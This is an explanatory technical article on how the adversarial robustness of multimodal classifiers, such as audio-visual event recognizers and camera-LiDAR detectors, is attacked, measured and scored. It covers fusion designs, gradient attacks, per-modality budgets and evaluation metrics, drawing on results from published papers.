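# Adversarial robustness of multimodal models: how it is measured and how uneven modalities change it

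## Multimodal classifiers and the attacks on them

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, sound, text or the distance points from a LiDAR scanner. A multimodal classifier combines its modalities to pick one label from a fixed list, for instance to flag a forbidden video or to spot a truck in front of a self-driving car. Its adversarial robustness is the extent to which its answers stay correct when someone slightly alters the inputs to make it make a mistake. Most early research on adversarial robustness dealt with models that took only images as input. When a model has several modalities, the attacker can choose which modality to alter, and the defender may hope that the unaltered ones still lead the model to the right answer.

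A common test case is audio-visual event recognition, in which a classifier names the event in a short video clip from its picture and soundtrack. Tian and Xu (2021) built a simple classifier of this kind in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* They trained it on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips. Their version has 27 classes of human action, such as chopping wood, ripping paper and tap dancing.

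### From a clip to a label

The classifier begins with two encoders, one per modality. An encoder is a network that turns a raw input into a shorter list of numbers, its features. Tian and Xu's sound encoder slides learned filters along the waveform, and their image encoder is a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, which reads a single frame. Call the resulting lists $f_a$ (audio) and $f_v$ (visual). The model joins them end to end, multiplies the joined list by a matrix of learned weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$ for each event. The result is one score per event. These scores are the logits:

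$$h = W[f_a; f_v] + b = W_a f_a + W_v f_v + b$$

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the event with the highest logit is the prediction.

*Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts its analysis from the right-hand form of the equation, in which each logit is the sum of a contribution from the sound, a contribution from the frame and a constant. In an invented clip of tap dancing, the sound adds 3.0 to the logit for tap dancing and 1.0 to the logit for chopping wood, the frame adds 2.0 and 1.5, and the constants are equal. Tap dancing leads by 2.5, with 2.0 from the sound and 0.5 from the frame. To make chopping wood win, an attacker who can change only the sound has to turn the sound's lead of 2.0 into a deficit of more than 0.5.

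Fusion is the step that combines the modalities, and models differ in how early it happens. *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (Nagrani, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines the options for a transformer, a network that cuts its inputs into patches and lets the patches exchange information layer by layer. The patches in this paper come from video frames and from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. If the network has $L$ layers and keeps the two modalities separate for the first $L_f$, fusion is early when $L_f = 0$, late when $L_f = L$, and middle (or "mid") anywhere in between. In late fusion, the model processes the two modalities separately through every layer and then averages their logits.

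Other papers define early and late fusion differently. Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency's survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017) calls fusion early when a model joins the features right after extracting them, and late when each modality has already produced its own decision. By that definition, Tian and Xu's classifier fuses early. By the layer count it is close to late fusion, since both encoders finish before their features are combined, and the final layer only adds two contributions. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) use "early" to mean attaching the visual features to the spectrogram itself, before the sound encoder processes it. Results about "early fusion" in one paper may therefore not apply to what another paper calls "early fusion".

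### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to make the model err. Its size is usually measured with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel or sound sample by a tiny amount. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the summed squares, so a limit on it restricts the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels or samples. The norm and its largest permitted value, $\varepsilon$, make up the attacker's budget. In a multimodal attack each modality has its own limit, $\varepsilon_a for the sound and $\varepsilon_v$ for the frame, and choosing these two values is difficult because pixels and sound waves share no common unit. An attack is single-modality if one of the limits is zero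 and joint if it changes both inputs.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why imperceptible changes to an input can matter, using only a linear score $w \cdot x$. If an attacker can change each entry of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the change that raises the score most is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ entries and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though the limit on each entry stays the same.

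For example, ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second is 160,000 numbers. If every weight has size 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an attacker can move the score by 1.6. Random noise that shifts each sample up or down by the same 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.004, which is 400 times less. This is why a classifier that handles hiss or grain well can still fail against an attacker. The attacker's perturbation also has very different sizes in the two norms, 0.01 in L-infinity and 4 in L2.

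Real classifiers are not linear, but an attacker can treat them as linear near a given input by computing a gradient. Training already uses a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, which is large when the model gives the true label $y$ a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes one full-sized step that way. For the sound in the running example, Tian and Xu write it as

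$$x_a^{adv} = x_a + \varepsilon_a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L}(x_a, x_v, y)\big)$$

The loss depends on the frame $x_v$ even though the attacker doesn't change it. A well-made attack on the sound accounts for the frame's contribution and works against it.

The sign function suits the L-infinity norm. For an L2 budget the fast gradient method (FGM) keeps the gradient's own proportions and rescales it to length $\varepsilon$:

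$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\|_2}$$

Both methods take little compute, and both rely on a linear approximation over the whole step. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) therefore classes FGM as a weak attack by modern standards, though still effective against models that had no robust training.

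Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many short ones of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the input back within the budget when a step exceeds it. Under L-infinity, it clips each entry to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Under L2, it scales the whole perturbation down to length $\varepsilon$, and the steps follow the rescaled gradient instead of its sign.

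Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers and is not a proof, but PGD has become the usual attack for measuring robustness.

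Testing a model only with a one-step attack can overstate its robustness, by an amount that varies a good deal. Tian and Xu's classifier labels 72.42% of clean Kinetics-Sounds clips correctly. A joint FGSM attack, which takes one step, cuts that to 8.18%, and a joint PGD attack, which takes several, cuts it to 0.77%. Yang and colleagues used a different model and an L2 budget of 0.5. On their version of the same dataset, accuracy was 28.8% under FGM and 26.8% under PGD. On VGGSound, a larger set of sound events, it was 15.7% under FGM and 5.6% under PGD.

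All these methods are white-box attacks: they need the model's gradients, and hence its weights. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, which means crafting the perturbation on their own model and using it against the target. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured the difference on image classifiers of that period. Many-step perturbations fooled the model they were made for 100% of the time, but three other ordinarily trained models only 16% to 23% of the time. One-step perturbations fooled the original model less often (72.3%) and the others slightly more often (25% to 28%), apparently because many steps fit the perturbation too closely to one model. Carrying over momentum from earlier steps raised transfer to between 36% and 49%.

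The gap persists in much newer systems. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that answer free-form questions about videos, altering only the soundtrack under an L-infinity limit. A single perturbation had to work on every clip, which is harder than the per-clip attacks above. With white-box access to the model VideoLLaMA2, the strongest version of the attack overturned 96% of previously correct answers on one multiple-choice benchmark and 13.8% on another, about musical performances. Transfer to other models was limited, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to.

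The best-known defense is adversarial training: attack the model while it is still learning, and train it to label the attacked examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where the inner part looks for the worst perturbation in the allowed set $S$ and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner part and cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which makes every training step several times more expensive, and in 2017 reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Cheaper one-step versions can collapse into "catastrophic overfitting", where the model resists the one-step attack it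 trains on and little else. Later variants counter this with random starting points or by reusing perturbations from the previous pass through the data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, applied such fast methods to multimodal models.

### Quality, preference and vulnerability

Papers on multimodal learning often call a model or a dataset "imbalanced", and the word covers at least three different things.

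Modality quality is how well one modality predicts the label by itself. Researchers usually measure it by training a model on that modality alone. In Tian and Xu's setup, a sound-only network classified 35.99% of Kinetics-Sounds clips correctly and a frame-only network 66.08%, so the frames had the higher quality.

Modality preference is how much a trained multimodal model's decision depends on one modality rather than the others. Researchers measure it by damaging or removing one input and seeing how much accuracy drops. *Listening without Looking* (2025) tests a video captioning model this way, using blank or noisy images, silent or noisy soundtracks, and videos whose images or sound have been swapped with those of another clip. The swaps are a useful check because blank frames and silence are unusual inputs, which may themselves cause errors.

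Modality vulnerability is how far an attacker can shift a model's decision by perturbing one modality by a given amount. Zhang and colleagues measured it in a model for sentiment and humor recognition by perturbing the features of one modality at a time, at the same relative strength. The damage differed markedly between modalities.

A modality's quality, the model's preference for it, and its vulnerability to attack need not match. An extreme case is the frame-only network, viewed as an audio-visual classifier that ignores the soundtrack. The sound in the clips is as informative as before, but the model has no preference for it, and attacks on it have no effect. Training can produce milder versions of such a preference. Preference is a property of the trained model, while quality depends on the data and the encoder.

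Preference and vulnerability are easier to confuse, because the modality a model prefers is often also the one more vulnerable to attack. Yang and colleagues tested models on Kinetics-Sounds with one modality missing, and then with one modality under a PGD attack of L2 radius 1.0. The table gives accuracy for ordinary joint training and for CRMT, their training method, which strengthens the weaker modality and then readjusts the weight of each.

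| Training | Clean | Frames missing | Sound missing | Frames attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 68.2% | 32.7% |

The ordinary model relies more on sound than on the frames, and it is also easier to fool through sound. With CRMT, the model relies slightly more on the frames, since losing them lowers its score by 19.8 points, against 16.7 for losing the sound. Yet an attack on the sound still lowers the score by 43.1 points, against 7.6 for an attack on the frames, so most of the difference in vulnerability remains. This fits Yang and colleagues' account, in which a model comes to prefer a modality because it separates the classes well, but that does not guarantee that the modality's encoder is stable under small changes. The comparison assumes that a radius of 1.0 is an equally generous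 limit for both inputs, which is debatable.

The results don't support the claim that these models prefer the worse modality, even though Tian and Xu found frames to be the better predictor on the same dataset. With its frames missing, Yang and colleagues' ordinary model still got 48.0% right from sound, well above the 35.99% of Tian and Xu's sound-only network. The two groups used different encoders, and the sound probably had higher quality in the later work.

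### The second input as a backup

A second input might serve as a backup when the first is attacked, but it might also mislead the model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, give an example of redundancy in a self-driving car: if an attacker corrupts the camera image, the LiDAR points still outline the truck, so a model that uses both should still get the answer right. The usual analogy is human perception, since people follow speech better when they can also see the speaker's lips. Tian and Xu point out that sight can also mislead hearing. In the McGurk effect, people who hear one syllable dubbed over the lip movements of another perceive a third.

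In the invented tap-dancing clip, the backup is the frame's lead of 0.5, which the attacker has to overcome as well as the sound's lead. But the sound also gives the attacker an input to attack that a frame-only classifier doesn't have. The table above doesn't show which effect is larger. It shows a fall to 11.0% under an attack on the sound, but not how a sound-only model would have done under the same attack, or how a frame-only model, which that attack can't affect, would have done.

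## How robustness is scored when several inputs can be attacked

A multimodal model's robustness score depends on which inputs the attack may change and by how much, and on how the score is calculated from the model's predictions under attack. Both the limits on the attack and the calculation can change which of two models looks more robust.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Suppose a model $f$ takes $k$ inputs, $x_1$ to $x_k$. Yang, Lin and colleagues define an attack on modality $i$ alone as the perturbation that raises the loss most while every other input stays clean:

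$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_1,\ldots,x_i+\delta,\ldots,x_k),\,y\big)$$

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, give a more general version, which also covers joint attacks. They studied object detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. If $I$ is the set of inputs the attacker can reach, the attacker solves

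$$\max_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_k} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_1+m_1\odot\delta_1,\ldots,x_k+m_k\odot\delta_k),\,y\big)$$

subject to $\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon_i$ for inputs in $I$ and $\delta_i = 0$ for the rest. With one input in $I$ this is a single-modality attack, and with two or more it is a joint attack. Each mask $m_i$ is 1 where the attacker may change the input and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Wang and colleagues used the masks to compare attacks on a whole street scene with attacks confined to the boxes around cars, which are closer to what someone could do physically. The mask is really part of the budget, since the same $\varepsilon$ allows much less damage inside a small box.

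One can also turn the problem around and ask for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Yang, Wei and colleagues define a robustness radius this way, for an example that the model labels correctly when clean:

$$P(x) = \min_{x'} \|x-x'\|_2 \quad \text{such that } h_y(x') = h_j(x') \text{ for some } j \ne y$$

The radius $P(x)$ is the shortest distance to a point where the true class ties with a rival. An example survives every attack smaller than its radius, so accuracy at a given budget is the share of examples whose radius exceeds that budget. Neither the radius nor the accuracy can be computed exactly for a large network, so researchers usually run PGD at a fixed budget and count the examples that survive. PGD can miss a successful perturbation, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true accuracy.

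### One shared radius or a limit for each modality

Yang, Wei and colleagues treat the whole input as one long list of numbers with a single L2 radius. For sound and frame together, that means

$$\|\delta_a\|_2^2 + \|\delta_v\|_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

Wang and colleagues, like Tian and Xu, instead give each modality its own limit. The attacker can then change both the sound and the frame up to their full limits, whereas under a shared radius, a larger change to the sound leaves less room to change the frame.

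In the invented tap-dancing clip, the model scores tap dancing 2.5 higher than chopping wood. Suppose each unit of L2 change can reduce that lead by 4 in the sound and by 3 in the frame. An attack on the sound alone with radius 0.5 reduces the lead by at most 2.0, which is not enough to change the answer. If the two inputs share that radius, the best split is 0.4 for the sound and 0.3 for the frame, which reduces the lead by 2.5 and produces a tie. Separate limits of 0.5 on each input allow a reduction of 3.5, and the model gets the clip wrong. "A joint attack with radius 0.5" could mean either a shared radius or separate limits, and a proof of robustness for one does not automatically hold for the other.

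This ambiguity disappears under the L-infinity norm. Because the norm measures only the largest change, limiting the joined input to $\varepsilon$ is the same as limiting each part to $\varepsilon$ separately.

Separate limits seem more natural when the inputs come from different devices, because tampering with a camera does not use up an attacker's ability to tamper with a LiDAR scanner. A shared radius is simpler because it needs only one number, but it requires assuming how much change in one input is equivalent to a given change in another. Zhang and colleagues use a third scheme in their strongest attack, in which the attacker divides a fixed total among the modalities.

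Under any scoring scheme, single-modality and joint results are comparable only when the attacks have matching limits. Yang, Wei and colleagues' ordinary Kinetics-Sounds model scored 26.8% under a joint PGD attack with a radius of 0.5, and 11.0% under a PGD attack on the sound alone with a radius of 1.0. Because the radii differ, these scores don't show that attacking the frames as well makes the attack weaker. At equal radii, a well-optimized joint attack can't do worse than an attack on one input, because the attacker could always leave the other input unchanged.

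### Equal numbers, unequal strength

A color frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. One second of sound at 16 kHz contains 16,000. If a perturbation has L2 length $\varepsilon$ and the input has $n$ values, the root-mean-square change per value is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. For a radius of 0.5 this gives

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0013 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{16{,}000}} \approx 0.0040$$

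The sound gets about three times as much change per value as the frame, and its radius would have to be about 0.16 to match. If the clip has ten seconds of sound instead of one, the sound's change per value falls to 0.00125, almost the same as the frame's. The meaning of "the same radius" therefore depends on the length of the clip. It also depends on how the software stores the data. Relative to the pixel range, a radius of 0.5 is 255 times as large when pixels run from 0 to 1 as when they run from 0 to 255.

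Matching the root-mean-square change would remove the effect of input length, but it wouldn't make the attacks equally strong. A change of 0.004 per sample is negligible in loud music but may be obvious in near silence. An attacker with an L2 budget may also put most of it into a few values, which the average doesn't show.

When the units differ, there isn't even a formula to apply. Wang and colleagues limit image changes in color intensities and LiDAR changes in meters, and use different letters for the two limits because they are "not directly comparable". In adversarial training they used 2 intensity units for the camera and 0.3 meters for the LiDAR points, but we can't tell from these numbers which limit is looser. For a model that judges the sentiment of movie reviews, Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed changes of 8/256 to the video, 0.8 to the audio features and one replaced word per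 sentence. The strictness of the text limit also varies with sentence length, since one word is a fifth of a five-word sentence but a thirtieth of a 30-word one.

Identical units can be misleading too. In the same group's driving experiment, the three inputs were all images (a color photograph and two depth maps), each with a limit of 16/256. That is a sixteenth of the brightness range in the photograph, but in a depth map that covered 80 meters on an even scale, it would move a surface by 5 meters.

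Two models can still be compared under the same attack on the same modality, such as LiDAR points shifted by up to 0.3 meters. The claim that a model's LiDAR input is more vulnerable than its camera input is much harder to support, because it requires a way to equate meters with color intensities. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy over a range of budgets, which helps with the first kind of comparison because a ranking that holds along the whole curve doesn't depend on one arbitrary limit, but it doesn't make budgets comparable across modalities. For joint attacks, a full plot would need one budget axis per modality. Tian and Xu set the two limits equal when they plot joint attacks, so their results cover one diagonal line through that space.

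Attacks can also be matched by how noticeable they are to people. Hussain and colleagues report two measures of this for their soundtrack attacks. LPIPS is a learned estimate of how different two pictures look, which they apply to spectrograms. SI-SNR compares the energy of the original sound with that of the perturbation, in decibels, where 0 means they are equal. One attack scored 0.08 on LPIPS, which they treat as low distortion, but −1.77 decibels on SI-SNR, meaning the perturbation carried about one and a half times the energy of the original sound. Since the two measures can give such different results for the same soundtrack, neither seems enough to determine how a sound attack compares with a picture attack.

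### Attacks on features instead of raw inputs

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of units by attacking further inside the model. They perturb the features that come out of the encoders and leave the raw inputs alone. One reason is practical: some data, such as tables of hospital records, have no agreed limit on what counts as a small change, and many multimodal datasets supply features that someone has already extracted. Their budget for modality $m$ is proportional to the size of its features $x_m$:

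$$\varepsilon_m = \lambda \,\|x_m\|_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the L2 norm applied to all the entries of an array. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the perturbation's norm can be up to a fifth of the features' norm in any modality. Doubling all the features also doubles the largest allowed perturbation, so a model can't improve its robustness score just by producing larger features.

Perturbing the features leaves the encoder out of the measurement. The test is too harsh if no actual sound or video would produce the perturbed features, and too lenient if the encoder turns a tiny change in the input into a huge change in the features.

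The paper contains a good example of the second danger. Zhang and colleagues trained a sentiment model with two penalties, one on large loss gradients and the other on the product of gradient size and feature size. They combined each penalty with four fast adversarial training methods, then ran PGD both on the features ($\lambda = 0.5$) and on the inputs ($\lambda = 0.1$).

| Fast training method | Gradient penalty, features attacked | Product penalty, features attacked | Gradient penalty, inputs attacked | Product penalty, inputs attacked |
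|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 68.49% | 75.83% | 9.58% | 7.15% |
| FGSM-EP | 68.58% | 74.52% | 50.03% | 29.51% |
| FGSM-MEP | 67.46% | 74.31% | 39.33% | 13.74% |
| FGSM-PCO | 65.58% | 72.80% | 53.67% | 2.76% |

The product penalty does better in all four comparisons when the attack is on the features, but worse in all four when it is on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the feature-space constraint. The absolute levels are not comparable across the two attacks, since $\lambda$ differs and the perturbed inputs may fall outside the range of natural data. But each ranking compares models under the same attack, so those differences can't explain why the ranking reverses. I think a feature-space result is weak evidence about input-space robustness until someone has also tested it with attacks on the inputs.

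An attack can also target the features while limiting the size of the perturbation at the input. Hussain and colleagues' most effective single objective pushes the audio encoder's output away from its clean value, but the limit applies to the waveform. This is still an input-space measurement, because an attacker could add the perturbation to a soundtrack.

### From attacked predictions to a score

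Robust accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly under attack. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter version, which counts an example only if the model labels it correctly both with and without the attack. The two scores differ when an attack accidentally turns a wrong answer into a right one. The stricter version is closer to a worst case, because an attacker can leave an example unchanged if the model already gets it wrong.

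The attack success rate, which Hussain and colleagues use, is the share of originally correct answers that the attack overturns. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ is clean accuracy and $A_{\text{both}}$ is the stricter robust accuracy,

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{both}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Papers often report only ordinary robust accuracy, but readers can use it to estimate the attack's success rate. Yang, Wei and colleagues' ordinary model had an accuracy of 0.643 on clean clips and 0.110 under the attack on sound. If no example became correct under attack, the success rate was $1 - 0.110/0.643$, or about 83%. Otherwise it was higher. For instance, if 2% of all the clips went from wrong to right, only 9% were right both before and after the attack, and the success rate was 86%.

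Hussain and colleagues publish enough numbers to test the conversion from accuracy to success rate. On one benchmark, their encoder attack lowered accuracy from 0.956 to 0.11, which implies a success rate of about 88.5%. They report 89.12%. Rounding in the 0.11 could account for most of the gap, and a few wrong answers that the attack accidentally made correct could account for the rest.

Success rate and robust accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. When Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked the frames, the implied success rate was higher against their CRMT model than against the ordinary one (10% versus 4%), yet CRMT still got more of the attacked clips right (68.2% versus 61.6%). People who rely on a model's answers will probably care most about robust accuracy. Success rate is more useful for studying the attack, because it excludes errors the model makes without being attacked.

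Evaluating an object detector may not produce a list of right and wrong answers to compare. Wang and colleagues use mean average precision, which summarizes how well the predicted boxes match the real objects across the whole test set. An attack can lower this score, but the score can't be converted into a success rate.

#### Combining the modalities

A multimodal model has one robust accuracy for each attacked input. Subtracting each from the clean accuracy gives the drop per modality, which for Yang, Wei and colleagues' ordinary model was 2.7 points for the frames and 53.3 for the sound. The two attacked accuracies average 36.3%. The worst-modality score is the lower of the two, 11.0%, which is the relevant score if an attacker can choose which input to alter.

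Even the worst-modality score assumes that the attacker picks one modality for the entire test set. An attacker who chooses a modality for each clip can lower accuracy further. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under an attack on sound and 60% under an attack on frames. Its accuracy against this attacker is still 60% if it gets the same clips right under both attacks, but 20% if the two sets of clips overlap as little as possible. The separate accuracies are the same in either case, so the researcher has to count the clips that the model gets right under both attacks.

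Every average needs a definition. On MIT-MUSIC, a set of instrument recordings, Tian and Xu report an "Avg." for their undefended network of 50.24% in their comparison of fusion methods and 37.50% in their comparison of defenses. The four underlying accuracies are the same in both comparisons, but only the first average includes the clean accuracy.

#### The ceiling without the attacked input

An attack can lower a model's score both by removing useful information from the attacked input and by making that input mislead the model. To separate these effects, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained, for each attack, a comparison model that never receives the attacked modality. They call it an oracle because using it requires knowing in advance which input the attacker will alter.

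One of their tasks was to name the action in a kitchen video from the picture, the motion between frames and the sound. Their standard model got 30.2% of clean clips right, but 0.0% when the picture was attacked. The oracle without the picture got 21.9%. Losing the picture's information therefore accounts for 8.3 points of the drop, and the model lost the other 21.9 because it had not learned to disregard the attacked picture. Their own defense reached 16.8%, which is low in absolute terms but about three-quarters of the oracle's accuracy.

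This ceiling isn't strictly an upper bound, though the paper calls it one. An attacked input may still carry some information that a robust model can use, and training varies from run to run. In the driving experiment, the defended model detected cyclists with an average precision of 85.8 while its LiDAR depth map was under attack, slightly above the oracle's 85.3.

An attack can also reduce accuracy to below that of random guessing. On the movie reviews, an attack on the text cut the standard model's accuracy at telling positive from negative to 39.50%, while random guessing would get 50%.

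### The relative improvement score and the ignored modality

A defense can get a good average by ignoring one of its inputs. Accuracy under an attack on that input then stays at the clean level. Tian and Xu call this a shortcut and designed their relative improvement score (RI) to penalize it. They first average the accuracies under attacks on the sound, on the frame and on both:

$$\mathrm{Avg} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(A_a + A_v + A_{av})$$

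They then add the clean accuracy $C$ and compare the defended model $m$ with an undefended audio-visual model $n$:

$$\mathrm{RI} = (C_m + \mathrm{Avg}_m) - (C_n + \mathrm{Avg}_n)$$

A model that ignores the sound should lose whatever the sound contributed on clean clips, and RI subtracts that loss. The table gives the Kinetics-Sounds results under a ten-step attack with momentum. PCL is a defense from image classification that pulls the features of each class closer together. All rows except RI are percentages.

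| Score | Undefended | Sound only | Frame only | PCL | Tian and Xu's defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.42 | 35.99 | 66.08 | 64.50 | 71.33 |
| Sound attacked | 11.18 | 0.10 | 66.08 | 62.98 | 44.72 |
| Frame attacked | 9.63 | 35.99 | 5.77 | 20.26 | 16.04 |
| Both attacked | 0.32 | 0.10 | 5.77 | 19.97 | 9.99 |
| Avg | 7.04 | 12.06 | 25.87 | 34.40 | 23.58 |
| RI | 0.00 | −31.41 | 12.49 | 19.44 | 15.45 |

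A network that uses only the frames has a higher average (25.87) than Tian and Xu's defense (23.58). RI reverses that order, as they intended, but it still gives the frame-only network a gain of 12.49, although that network has no defense. The network loses 6.34 points on clean clips and gains 18.83 on the average, mostly because an attack on the sound cannot affect it. Even if every attack on its frames had succeeded, its RI would have been about +8.6.

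The penalty also depends on the strength of the attack. With one-step FGSM, the frame-only network's RI is +4.55 on Kinetics-Sounds and −9.29 on MIT-MUSIC. With the momentum attack, the MIT-MUSIC figure rises to +16.03 because the attack hurts the undefended model far more than it hurts the frame-only one. RI is therefore only a partial remedy, and Tian and Xu conclude that evaluations should penalize biased models further.

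PCL still receives both inputs, but attacking the sound lowers its accuracy by only 1.5 points, and attacking both inputs lowers it by only 0.3 points more than attacking the frame alone. Tian and Xu reasonably infer that PCL relies almost entirely on vision, and object that it has failed to learn an effective multimodal model. Yet PCL also has the best accuracy in the table when both inputs are attacked, and is much more accurate than the frame-only network when the frame is attacked, so some of its robustness must come from something other than its reliance on vision. Whether ignoring the sound is a fault depends on what the sound is for. It will be a problem for a user who needs the model to work in the dark, but may not be for one who added sound to gain a few points of accuracy.

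The worst-modality score is a better measure than RI for the frame-only network. That network's lowest single-modality accuracy is 5.77%, below the undefended model's 9.63%, so relying only on frames does not raise its score. PCL still scores highest, at 20.26%. The worst-modality score ignores clean accuracy, so the two should be reported together.

### What a complete report should state

A reader who wants to compare two multimodal robustness results needs the following:

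- The norm, the number of steps, any mask, and what the attacker knows. For a defended model, the attack should work against the defense as well. Yang, Lin and colleagues computed their ten-step attacks with full access to the defended model, including the part that tries to spot the altered input.
- The limit for each modality in its own unit, the range of the raw values and the number of values per input. For a joint attack, also whether the modalities share one radius. If the attack is on features, there should be an input-space check.
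- Clean accuracy, accuracy under an attack on each modality alone, and accuracy under a joint attack at the same limits, preferably over a range of budgets. A joint attack that leaves higher accuracy than one of its single-modality versions needs a better optimizer.
- The formula for any average or success rate, with the separate accuracies behind it.
- Results for models that use fewer modalities, under the same attacks. These supply the ceiling and make it easier to recognize a defense that has stopped using one of its inputs.
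- The size of the test set. MIT-MUSIC has 104 test videos, so each video is worth almost a full percentage point, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Wang and colleagues tested on 202 driving scenes.
- Any modality that nobody attacked. Yang, Wei and colleagues tested a classifier that names dishes from a photograph and a text. They ran gradient attacks only on the photograph, because words are not continuous values, and accuracy fell from 82.18% to 72.81%. Without the text, the same model scored 4.97%.

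## Whether clean inputs protect a model when one input is attacked

A second input might serve as a backup because it shares information with the first. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) examines this argument in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly.

### How far shared information can help

Their model has two sources. Source 1 contains a private quantity $z_1$ and a shared one $z_3$. Source 2 contains its own private quantity $z_2$ and another copy of $z_3$. The correct output is $y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$, and a fusion model can take the shared quantity from either copy:

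$$f = (\beta_1 z_1 + g_1 z_3) + (\beta_2 z_2 + g_2 z_3), \qquad g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$$

Every such split of $\beta_3$ gives zero error on clean data, so clean accuracy can't distinguish a good split from a bad one. Under attack the splits differ. An attacker who can change each number in source 1 by $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by $\varepsilon(|\beta_1| + |g_1|)$, and likewise for source 2. With invented weights of $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 10$, the largest shifts are:

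| Model | Source 1 attacked | Source 2 attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Even split ($g_1 = 5$, $g_2 = 5$) | 6ε | 6ε |
| Uneven split ($g_1 = 1$, $g_2 = 9$) | 2ε | 10ε |
| Opposed weights ($g_1 = -10$, $g_2 = 20$) | 11ε | 21ε |
| Source 2 only | 0 | 11ε |

The larger of the two shifts is at least 6ε under every split, so shared information can divide the damage between the sources but can't remove it. The even split suffers about half as much damage as the source-2 model. The uneven split loses most of that advantage, and the opposed weights are worse than having only one source. Ordinary least squares would produce the even split here, but a deep network trained on clean data isn't guaranteed to learn it.

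Kim and Ghosh also tested AVOD, a detector that locates cars in 3D from camera and LiDAR, by adding random noise to one input at a time. On easy-to-detect cars, its score fell from 76.4 to 47.4 when the noise was on the more damaging of the two inputs. They then trained it with noise on each input in turn, updating it on whichever caused the larger loss. This raised the worst score to 71.7, and the clean score barely changed, at 76.3. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of 191 on a color scale of 255, but it was random rather than chosen by an attacker.

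### One attacked input against two clean ones

Yang, Lin and colleagues gave the clean inputs a better chance of protecting the model by testing models with three inputs, so that two were always clean. Their kitchen-video model, trained on the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, has to name both a verb (out of 126) and a noun (out of 331). Attacking the picture, the motion or the sound alone cut its accuracy from 30.2% to 0.0%, and its accuracy on the verb fell from 59.0% to 0.2% or less. On KITTI, a driving dataset, attacks on the photograph cut average precision for cars from 93.5 to 14.3, attacks on the stereo depth map cut it to 3.6, and attacks on the LiDAR depth map cut it to 1.6.

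These models joined the features of the three inputs. Averaging the outputs of three separately trained models did no better, and action accuracy fell from 27.6% to 0.0%. Unlike a majority vote, averaging doesn't limit how much one input can contribute. If two clean inputs each favor the right label by 3 and the attacked input favors a wrong one by 7, the sum favors the wrong label by 1, although a majority vote would have been correct. When encoders are trained only on clean data, a small perturbation can produce a very large wrong score.

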